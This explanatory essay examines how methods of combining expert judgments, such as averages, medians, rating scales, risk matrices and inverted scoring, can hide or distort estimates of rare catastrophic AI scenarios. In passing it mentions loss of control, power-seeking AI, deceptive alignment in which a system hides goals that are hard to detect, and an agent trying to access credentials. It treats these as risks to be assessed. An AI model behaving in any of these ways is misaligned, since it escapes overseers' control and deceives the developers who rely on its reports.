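# How Methods of Combining Expert Opinion Affect Rare Catastrophic AI Scenarios

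## What is being combined, and what counts as a tail scenario?

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgments about something that nobody can measure directly. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own field, and warns that it is not a cheap alternative to doing the science. Organisations use it when a decision cannot be delayed. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives examples of the questions: how likely a ransomware attack on a regional hospital is to succeed, how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100, and how safe an unbuilt reactor design is. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed five nuclear plants for a study it published in 1990, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

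An aggregation rule is a formula or procedure that combines the many judgments from an expert elicitation into one. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, distinguish behavioural rules, under which the group has to agree on a single judgment, from mathematical ones, such as a simple average. Most of the mathematical rules they tried scored much alike across their three datasets of predictions. But the choice of rule can matter a great deal for tail scenarios, which are outcomes that most experts think improbable and that would usually be very harmful. Two reasonable rules can turn the same ten answers about such an outcome into figures that differ fifty-fold.

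### Why AI catastrophe is a matter for judgment

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI risk modelling lacks comparable records, because the catastrophes in question have not occurred and there are few documented near misses. Waiting for a catastrophe in order to test a model would defeat the model's purpose, which is to help people avoid one. Nobody can therefore check whether these forecasts are well calibrated, meaning whether events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A forecaster who often says 80% is well calibrated if the event follows about four times in five, but forecasts of human extinction never produce such a series of outcomes.

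Other fields have partly worked around the lack of past disasters. Jackson and colleagues recount how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them into a probability for the whole accident. This method requires engineers to list the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the related point that most natural and ecological catastrophes have established statistical models, whereas an AI catastrophe is hard even to describe in advance. Modellers therefore ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses experts to estimate how much risk an AI system's capabilities add, and cites the nuclear industry as precedent.

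Experts disagree widely about catastrophic AI scenarios. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it would be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. No single number can represent both views, so any rule that produces one involves a choice, explicit or not, about how to treat each.

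### The form of an answer

Experts may choose a level on a scale, state the probability of an event, or estimate a quantity such as a date or a death toll. Eight terms describe most of what happens to their answers afterwards.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale (or Likert scale) | Ordered steps, which need not be equally large | 1 = very unlikely, 5 = very likely |
| Probability | Chance of an event, from 0 to 1 | 1%, or 0.01 |
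| Odds | Chance that it happens divided by chance that it does not, p/(1−p) | 1% is odds of 1 to 99 |
| Log-odds | Logarithm of the odds | 50% is 0; 1% is about −4.6; 0.1% is about −6.9 |
| Mean | Sum of the answers divided by their number | 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 43% have a mean of 10% |
| Median | Middle answer when all stand in order | The same five answers have a median of 2% |
| Quantile | Value at which a quantity reaches a given probability | A 10% chance of arrival by 2030 makes 2030 the 10% quantile |
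| Distribution | The full spread of probability over possible values | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 |

Log-odds are the least familiar of these, but they are useful because they show differences between small probabilities that are easy to miss in percentages. A drop from 1% to 0.1% and a drop from 50% to 49.1% are both 0.9 percentage points, but the first cuts the risk to a tenth and the second hardly changes it. In log-odds, the drops are about 2.3 and 0.04.

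The mean and median can also differ widely in real surveys. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The same answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### Three things called "the tail"

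The word "tail" covers three different things in this subject, and a rule that preserves one of them may erase another.

If ten experts each assign a 1% probability to a catastrophe, the mean and median are both 1%, and no sensible formula will distort that estimate. A rating scale might, because all ten would tick "very unlikely", as they would for a one-in-a-million event.

Now suppose that nine of the ten experts say 0.1% and one says 50%. Here the tail is a large probability held by a small minority of the experts. The median is 0.1%, the same as it would be without the tenth expert. The mean is 5.09%, about fifty times higher, and almost all of it comes from that one expert. The mean reflects the dissent, but it is far from every expert's own estimate.

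The extreme end of a quantity can be lost even when the experts agree completely. For example, ten experts might all believe that a certain kind of AI accident has a 90% chance of killing 100 people and a 10% chance of killing a million. If asked for the median of their own distribution, all ten would say 100, so the mean and median of their answers would also be 100. The organisers would lose the possibility of a million deaths by asking each expert for a single number, before combining any answers. Averaging the experts' full distributions would keep the 10% chance.

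The same is true of dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. In one group the median answers were 2023, 2048 and 2080. The 2048 figure alone leaves out that these respondents typically saw a 10% chance 25 years earlier. Across all groups, the 50% year had a median of 2040 but a mean of 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. So although averaging probabilities keeps a minority's high estimate visible, averaging dates can move the result away from the early years that a worried reader cares about.

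### Why 1% can matter more than 50%

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a "set of triplets": what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Expected loss folds the likelihood and the consequence into one figure by multiplying them. Compare two scenarios:

- a 50% chance of 1,000 deaths, with an expected loss of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 deaths;
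- a 1% chance of 1,000,000 deaths, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths.

At a probability of 1%, the unlikely scenario weighs twenty times as much as the likely one. At 0.05% the two weigh the same, and at 0.01% the unlikely one weighs only a fifth as much. The ranking therefore depends on whether the experts mean 1% or 0.01%, and a method that records both as "very unlikely" loses the information needed to rank the scenarios.

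The same multiplication also magnifies errors. If an expert writes 1% only because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, the 10,000 expected deaths are an artefact of the questionnaire. In the panel of nine and one, with a million lives at stake, the median implies an expected loss of 1,000 deaths and the mean implies 50,900. The tenth expert's estimate accounts for the whole difference, so it matters whether that estimate is credible.

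Expected loss alone does not settle what to do. A government might reasonably treat a certain loss of 10,000 lives very differently from a 1% chance of losing a million, even though the expected loss is the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that rare, catastrophic attacks can make up a substantial part of expected harm, but that decision-makers may prefer to hear the probability that harm exceeds some level.

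### Four places where a tail can be lost

An expert's belief passes through four stages before it reaches a policymaker: the answer scale, the interaction between experts, the pooling formula and the published summary. Any of these stages can remove a tail, and later stages cannot restore it.

A scale can cut off severity as well as likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a severity scale whose top score, 5, starts at outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two million deaths and human extinction would both score 5. Words without numbers are worse, and Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* treats purely qualitative uncertainty language as inadequate.

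Many elicitations show experts what the others said and let them revise their answers; the Delphi method does this in repeated anonymous rounds. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, caution that such feedback may draw experts with extreme ratings towards the majority. They describe a panel on ultrafine air pollution whose members rated, discussed and rated again. The changes seemed to come mostly from new arguments or a more uniform reading of the question, but Knol and colleagues allow that some peer effect may have remained, since peer pressure is common and hard to identify. Even one revision can greatly change the average. If one of ten experts moves from 50% to 5% while the other nine stay at 0.1%, the mean drops from 5.09% to 0.59%, and a reader who sees only the final round cannot tell that anyone said 50%.

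Pooling formulas differ in how they treat outliers, as the panel of nine and one showed for the mean and the median. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe an intermediate option, the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. In their example, 95 people give an event a probability of 99% and five give it 50%. This means 95 people put the probability that the event won't happen at 1%, and five put it at 50%. The plain mean of these answers is 3.45%. Trimming a tenth of the answers removes all five of the 50% answers and lowers the mean to 1%.

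Even when experts' answers are pooled carefully, the summary can omit important information. "The median was 5%" accurately reports the 2023 survey but leaves out most of what the surveyed researchers said. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) wrote for the European Food Safety Authority, lists eight ways an assessment can express uncertainty, including an unqualified conclusion, a precise probability and a full distribution. Reducing the distribution to a single probability always loses information. Knol and colleagues discuss a study of genetically modified crops whose first publication mostly gave the mean, minimum and maximum of the experts' answers. Later publications broke the results down by expert because the researchers had come to regard the disagreement as one of their most important findings.

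### Hiding a tail and discounting a mistake

A low published figure is not necessarily wrong. In the earlier example, nine experts answered 0.1% and one answered 50%, so organisers who publish the median would report 0.1%. If the tenth expert had seen test results that the others had not, the median would hide a warning. But if the tenth expert took "catastrophe" to include any fatal accident, the median would properly limit the effect of a misunderstanding. The ten answers and the published figure are the same in both cases, so nobody outside the group can tell from them which happened.

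Knol and colleagues point out that the share of experts who give an estimate need not be proportional to the chance that the estimate is right. Agreement among nine of ten experts is therefore not close to proof, though this is no reason to give the tenth expert's estimate extra weight. They trace differences between experts to different background information, different readings of the question, or more fundamental disagreement, and they recommend asking for written reasons, partly so that readers can interpret outliers properly. Those reasons matter more than usual for AI catastrophe because there is no record of outcomes to check estimates against. Anyone who claims that a survey obscured the tail therefore needs some reason to think the high estimates deserved weight, beyond the gap between the survey's mean and median.

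## What does averaging scores on a rating scale do to a catastrophe?

Many surveys report the average score on a rating scale, such as one that runs from 1 for "negligible" harm to 5 for "catastrophic" harm. If one expert answers 1 and another answers 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had answered 3. This makes sense only if the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 5. The steps on a severity scale are rarely equal, because level 5 can stand for ten thousand times as many deaths as level 3.

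### The assumption of equal steps

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the arithmetic they allow, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies his classification to risk scores. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. Temperatures form an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful. Weights and probabilities form a ratio scale, on which one value can also be twice another. An average relies on differences, so it needs at least an interval scale, and ratings such as "severe" and "catastrophic" are only ordinal. Replacing those words with 4 and 5 adds no information about the gap between them. Krisper remarks that people wouldn't multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but that multiplying them seems plausible once they have numbers.

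Changing the numbers makes the problem visible. Krisper lists several ways in which organisations number five levels from "very low" to "very high", among them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose two experts rate two scenarios:

| | Ratings | Average using 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario X | medium, medium | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Scenario Y | very low, high | 2.5 | 4.5 |

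X is the worse scenario under one numbering and Y under the other. Both numberings put the levels in the same order, so the experts' answers give no reason to prefer either. Using 1 to 5 is therefore a judgment about how much worse a catastrophe is than a lesser harm, although organisers rarely present it as one. The median rating does not depend on the numbering in this way, but it would not change if a worried minority raised their ratings from 4 to 5.

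A likelihood scale can hide the differences between small probabilities before anyone averages the scores, and how much it hides depends on the width of its bands. If an organiser divides the range from 0 to 100% into five equal bands, everything up to 20% scores 1. Krisper also shows a logarithmic version with upper limits of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. On that scale a risk of 0.05% scores 2, one of 2% scores 4 and one of 19% scores 5. The logarithmic scale loses detail at the top, where 19% and 90% share a score, but this is usually acceptable for questions about rare catastrophes.

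### When averages reverse a ranking

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales. Every article they found that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as measurements with equal steps. They showed that this practice can produce false differences, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two averages. Averaging several ratings together did not reduce these errors.

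They recommend ordered-probit models instead. Such a model assumes that each respondent's opinion lies somewhere on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into the answer categories. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data, so the categories can have different widths. This describes opinion better, but it only partly solves the problem for risk surveys. The widths reflect how responses are spread over the categories, and no statistical model can reveal from ticks in a box marked "catastrophic" whether respondents had one million deaths in mind or eight billion.

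Some methodologists defend averaging ratings as good enough for comparing groups, and in many surveys the two approaches will lead to the same conclusion. Averages are harder to defend for catastrophic risks, because two risks can have similar typical ratings but very different shares of 5s, and those shares may be what a policymaker most needs to know.

Organisations often combine a severity score with a likelihood score in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls "range compression", and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

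Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The small spill has negligible severity, so its overall rating is "medium", while the large spill is rated "high". But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times what the higher-rated leak spills.

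According to Cox, matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events tend to be rarer. Matrices can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix grades each as low (below 0.5) or high (above 0.5). A risk with one high grade is "medium" and a risk with none is "low".

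- Frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 make a medium risk, with an expected loss of 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065.
- Frequency 0.35 and severity 0.40 make a low risk, with an expected loss of 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14.

The low risk is more than twice as large. Among all risks whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so someone who always dealt with medium risks before low ones would be wrong each time. AI risks may well show a similar negative correlation between frequency and severity, since most experts think the worst outcomes are less likely than the moderate ones.

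### A ranking built on simple averages

The best-known annual ranking of global risks, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), uses "a simple average" of severity scores. Respondents scored 33 risks for severity from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Altogether, 1,105 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated at least one risk. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, which the World Economic Forum notes is the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons.

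That rise shows that respondents expect AI to do much more harm later than sooner. But the ranks do not show how many people fear a disaster. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents give one risk a 3 and the other ten give it a 7, while all 100 give another risk a 4. The averages are 3.4 and 4.0, so the risk that nobody considers extreme ranks higher.

The survey's wording is also ambiguous. It asked for the "likely impact" of each risk, and the published method doesn't tie the seven scores to death tolls or sums of money. A respondent who thinks AI will probably do little harm but might kill millions could reasonably answer 2 for the most likely outcome or 7 for the worst one. Cox made the same objection to risk matrices, arguing that nobody can objectively put an uncertain consequence into a single severity category.

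### Spreading 100 points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues avoided this by asking experts for a distribution. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was by 2030. An expert who thought negligible harm was most likely but catastrophe was possible could record both views by putting, for example, 70 points on "negligible" and 20 on "catastrophic".

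The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

They report both the average severity score and the average probability of the catastrophic level. These are the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual:

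| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. "False information" covers systems that inadvertently spread errors. The mean severity scores for these two risks differ by only 0.05 points, but the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as one from false information.

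The scores are close because two differences nearly cancel. The experts put fewer points on "catastrophic" for false information than for dangerous capabilities, but they expected false information to do somewhat more harm otherwise. Without the points on "catastrophic", the average is about 3.21 for false information and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

Some of the gaps in the table may be noise. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics overlap considerably, and partly different groups of experts rated them, so the tie at 3.49 is weak evidence that the average hides a real difference. The contrast with false information is stronger evidence because those intervals barely overlap.

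Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, but only by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities dropped to 12%, and the chance from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7%. A reader who saw only the severity scores would conclude that mitigation helps a little with everything. The catastrophe figures suggest that the experts expected it to prevent a large share of the worst outcomes, and that two risks with equal scores before mitigation would differ clearly after it.

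### How fast the harm grows behind the scores

MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study, published the definitions that the experts used. There were ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. The definitions for physical harm and financial loss show how the levels grow:

| Score | Physical harm | Financial loss |
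|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

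Each one-point step from level 1 to level 4 multiplies the upper limit for financial loss by 100. The step from level 3 to level 4 multiplies the upper limit for casualties by about 10,000. The scores therefore behave roughly like logarithms of the harm, so averaging them is very different from averaging the harm itself.

Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance of a $10,000 loss, at the top of level 1, and a 50% chance of a $10 billion loss, at the top of level 4. The average score is 2.5. Each level's upper limit is 100 times the previous one, so 2.5 corresponds to a loss of $10 million, halfway between the upper limits of levels 2 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. But the expected loss is about $5 billion, 500 times as much. Anyone who reads 2.5 as "between minor and substantial" will badly underestimate the expected loss.

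To their credit, Saeri and colleagues published more than the score. They asked experts for distributions because a single category "collapses experts' uncertainty about outcomes", and they made the data public. Their main finding is that, under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Averaging the experts' points separately for each severity level shows that probability, whereas converting the points into a score first hides it. Even then, an average of 21.5% doesn't show whether most experts said about 20% or a minority said far more. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement over severity was largest in the tails.

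A separate catastrophic category can also make a tail look worse than it is. The experts had to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, so a $150 billion loss with no deaths counts as a catastrophe, as does human extinction. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different participants and questions may explain part of that gap, but the definition clearly matters.

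The boundaries between levels were also partly a matter of convenience. "Catastrophic" at first began at $10 billion, but pilot testers objected that this was too low, since some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion. They also doubt that all the outcomes described at one level are equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They warn that small changes in these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

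### Two panels with the same average

A made-up pair of panels shows how much a mean score can conceal. Both use the five levels above.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | 20% | 40% |
| 2, minor | 30% | 20% |
| 3, substantial | 30% | 5% |
| 4, severe | 15% | 15% |
| 5, catastrophic | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean score** | **2.55** | **2.55** |
| **Substantial or worse** | **50%** | **40%** |

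The mean is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its share of the points. For panel A this is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25, or 2.55, and for panel B it is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.60 + 1.00, also 2.55. Panel B thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely as panel A does, but it also thinks negligible harm is twice as likely, and the low scores offset the high ones.

The panels differ clearly in expected deaths. If the five levels mean 0, 0, 10, 10,000 and 1,000,000 deaths, figures chosen only for illustration, then panel A expects about 51,500 deaths and panel B about 201,500. Almost all of the difference comes from level 5, which accounts for 97% of the expected deaths even in panel A.

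Reporting a second number alongside the mean does not necessarily help. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the study's results, plots each risk by its mean score and by its probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. Panel A is the worked example in the chart's notes, which describe its 50% as the "tail probability". Half of all outcomes is too large a share to be called a tail, and "substantial" harm begins at a single casualty or a loss of $1 million. On this chart, panel B would appear directly below panel A, as the less worrying risk. A regulator concerned with frequent, moderate accidents might agree with that ordering, but one trying to prevent mass deaths should not. MIT FutureTech also publishes a chart that shows all five levels separately, which would make the difference between the panels obvious.

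### Averaging twice

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), an older study, shows what happens when researchers average scores and then average the averages. To map possible futures for advanced AI, the team described 47 conditions under 14 headings. These included an AI arms race, weak international governance and a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability within minutes, hours or days. Respondents from AI companies, universities, government and online forums rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The team collected 79 surveys on likelihood but 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

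Kilian and colleagues averaged the answers for each condition on a scale from 0 to 1. Fast takeoff had the highest impact, at 0.88, with a likelihood of 0.45. An arms race came second, with an impact of 0.86 and a likelihood of 0.67. The team then paired conditions and averaged their scores. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans in all domains, had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51. A competitive takeoff, meaning rapid progress that governments and companies actively pursue, had an impact of 0.50 and a likelihood of 0.55. Together, they had an impact of about 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.53. After removing duplicates and inconsistent combinations, the team had 1,120 pairs. They used the k-means algorithm to group pairs with similar values, then wrote four scenarios from the groups.

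Averaging pairs pulls extreme impacts towards the middle. A pair can never score higher than its more harmful member, so the method cannot represent two dangers that make each other worse. Pairing a severe condition with a milder one also lowers the score, whether or not the milder one would reduce the harm. For example, respondents gave a fast takeoff an impact of 0.88, but gave only 0.20 to advanced AI first appearing in the United States or Europe. A fast takeoff there scores (0.88 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.54, although it is hard to see why the location should remove more than a third of the impact.

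The extreme scenario, "Emergence", was still among the four final scenarios. It combines a fast takeoff with an arms race, and Kilian and colleagues describe it as somewhat unlikely but very high in impact. Most of its conditions had high impact scores, so averaging lowered its score less. A catastrophe that depended on one extreme condition among several ordinary ones would have been less likely to stand out.

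Averaging the probabilities of two events is the wrong way to find the probability that both happen. That probability cannot be higher than the probability of the less likely event. If AGI has a probability of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, the probability of both is at most 51%, so the study's 0.53 is impossible as a probability. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%. Depending on how they are related, it could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

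The error grows when one of the events is rare. Averaging a 1% event with a 99% event gives 50%, though the chance of both happening is at most 1%. The error also grows with the number of conditions. A complete future in the model needs one condition from each of the 14 headings. If each condition had an independent probability of 50%, the combination would have a chance of about one in 16,000, but the average would still be 50%. Averaging therefore exaggerates the likelihood of a detailed scenario while playing down its impact.

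Kilian and colleagues would object that they were not making forecasts. They say they wanted to outline plausible futures and told respondents to rank conditions along a spectrum. The scores support that reading, because the likelihoods for three regions in which advanced AI might first appear (0.78, 0.54 and 0.27) add up to 1.59, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. A team can still use the scores as rough ratings of plausibility when choosing which futures to write about. But Kilian and colleagues also refer to them as percentages, and a reader could easily mistake a likelihood of 0.53 for a 53% chance.

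The answer scale could inflate the likelihood of rare events before any averaging. One version of the likelihood form defined "very unlikely" as 5 to 20% in its opening instructions and as 0 to 10% further down. Under the opening definition, a respondent who thought a condition had a 0.1% chance had no accurate option to choose. If every panelist held that view and chose "very unlikely", and an analyst replaced the answer with the middle of its range, the published likelihood would be 12.5%, which is 125 times what the panel believed. Even the 0 to 10% definition would turn 0.1% into 5%. Krisper notes that people also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would push some of these answers up to "unlikely".

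## Does inverted scoring bring unlikely scenarios back?

Inverted scoring reverses a likelihood scale so that less likely scenarios receive higher scores. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), an organiser subtracts every rating from 6, so a scenario that all the experts rated 1 gets a 5. The organiser then multiplies the reversed score by a severity score, aiming to put unlikely catastrophes near the top of the results, where policymakers will see them. This moves unlikely catastrophes up, but it also moves up fairly harmless events that experts think unlikely, and moves down catastrophes that experts think likely.

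### A proposal without a published example

No published AI study appears to have used inverted scoring. Kilian and colleagues might have had reason to use it, since they judged their "Emergence" scenario unlikely but very harmful. However, they scored likelihood in the usual direction throughout. Their worksheet for respondents, *AI Alternative Futures*, has five likelihood bands, from "highly unlikely" (0 to 10%) to "highly likely" (91 to 100%).

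Other AI surveys do the same or don't use likelihood ratings. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of 29 European experts on AI governance, used 1 for "very unlikely" and 5 for "very likely". Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities, so they had no ratings to reverse. An AI survey that used inverted scoring may still exist, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review that covers 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024 alone. Until someone finds one, inverted scoring is a proposal, and the case for it rests on its arithmetic and on similar methods in other fields.

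### Reversed scores in other fields

Psychologists often reverse-code questionnaire scores. A survey of attitudes to AI might ask people to rate their agreement with "AI will improve my life" and "AI worries me" from 1 to 5. Someone who likes AI will agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so the researcher subtracts the second rating from 6 before averaging the two. A high number then means a favourable attitude on both statements. Inverted scoring has the opposite effect, because a high severity score is a reason to worry more about a scenario while a high inverted likelihood score is a reason to worry less, and multiplying them mixes the two.

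Reversed scales also confuse people. Kilian's worksheet described the impact scale as running from "greatly increase to greatly decrease security", but the call for participants, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, described it as running from "greatly increase to decrease risk", the opposite direction. A respondent who chose "greatly increase" could have meant that a development was very good or very bad. If organisers asked experts to rate likelihood on a reversed scale, anyone who ticked 1 out of habit to mean "very unlikely" would be recorded as answering "very likely". Organisers can avoid this by asking the question in the ordinary way and reversing the answers themselves.

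Engineers use a reversed score in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety-critical industries such as aerospace and medical devices. They list the ways in which a system could fail, then score each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. They multiply the three scores, typically from 1 to 10, to get a "risk priority number", and deal with the highest numbers first. The detection score runs backwards compared with its name, because a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Here are two invented failures:

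| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Severity × occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy to detect | 6 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| Rare and hard to detect | 9 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 162 |

The detection score raises the rare failure above the common one. This is reasonable because a failure that nobody notices can do more harm before anyone stops it. Engineers don't invert the occurrence score because rarity doesn't make a failure worse.

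*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to AI. One of its examples is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides goals its developers would not want. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and detection as very poor, which gives an extreme score. Poor detection is also a reason to doubt the low occurrence score, because if developers would usually miss a deceptive system, rarely finding one is little evidence of how common such systems are.

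FMEA is therefore a better-founded way to raise the priority of some rare AI risks, but it multiplies ordinal scores, a weakness it shares with the risk matrices that Cox criticised. The scores can also be hard to reproduce. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models can speed up drafting an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results.

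Two versions of FMEA for AI systems leave the detection score out of their risk formulas. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead lists warning signs for each failure, such as an AI agent trying to access credentials. It estimates safety risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by the expected severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure. In both, a more probable failure gets a higher score.

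### What subtracting from 6 does

Suppose n experts give the ratings x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean of the inverted ratings is

((6 − x₁) + (6 − x₂) + … + (6 − xₙ)) / n = 6 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

The mean of the inverted ratings is 6 minus the ordinary mean. Anyone can calculate it from the published average alone, so it cannot contain any information that the average lost. Inversion reverses the order of the scenarios but doesn't change the spread of the answers, because subtracting every rating from 6 keeps the distances between them the same.

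Panels A and B, for example, both had a mean severity of 2.55. Reversing their scores gives both a mean of 3.45, which still doesn't show how they differ.

Inverted scoring also has the perverse effect of lowering a catastrophe's score when a minority of experts think it likely. If nine experts rate a catastrophe's likelihood as 1 and the tenth rates it as 5, the mean is 1.4 and the inverted mean is 4.6. If the tenth expert then changes the rating to 1, the inverted mean rises to 5, even though no expert now thinks the catastrophe likely.

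### Kilian's scores, both ways

Kilian and colleagues scored impact and likelihood from 0 to 1, so the inverted likelihood is 1 minus the likelihood. The table compares the two methods for six of the study's 47 conditions. "Power-seeking" means that AI systems acquire resources and become hard to control, and "low-capability AI" means that AI improves only marginally on the systems of 2022.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood | Impact × likelihood | Impact × (1 − likelihood) |
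|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Power-seeking | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Goal alignment unsolved | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Advanced AI within 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Low-capability AI | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Inverting the likelihoods moves a fast takeoff from fourth place to first, as supporters of the method would want. But it also moves low-capability AI from last place to third, just above power-seeking and an arms race. Respondents thought an arms race was much more likely than low-capability AI and gave it more than twice the impact. A measure of risk should never rank a scenario below one that is both milder and less likely, as inverted scoring does here.

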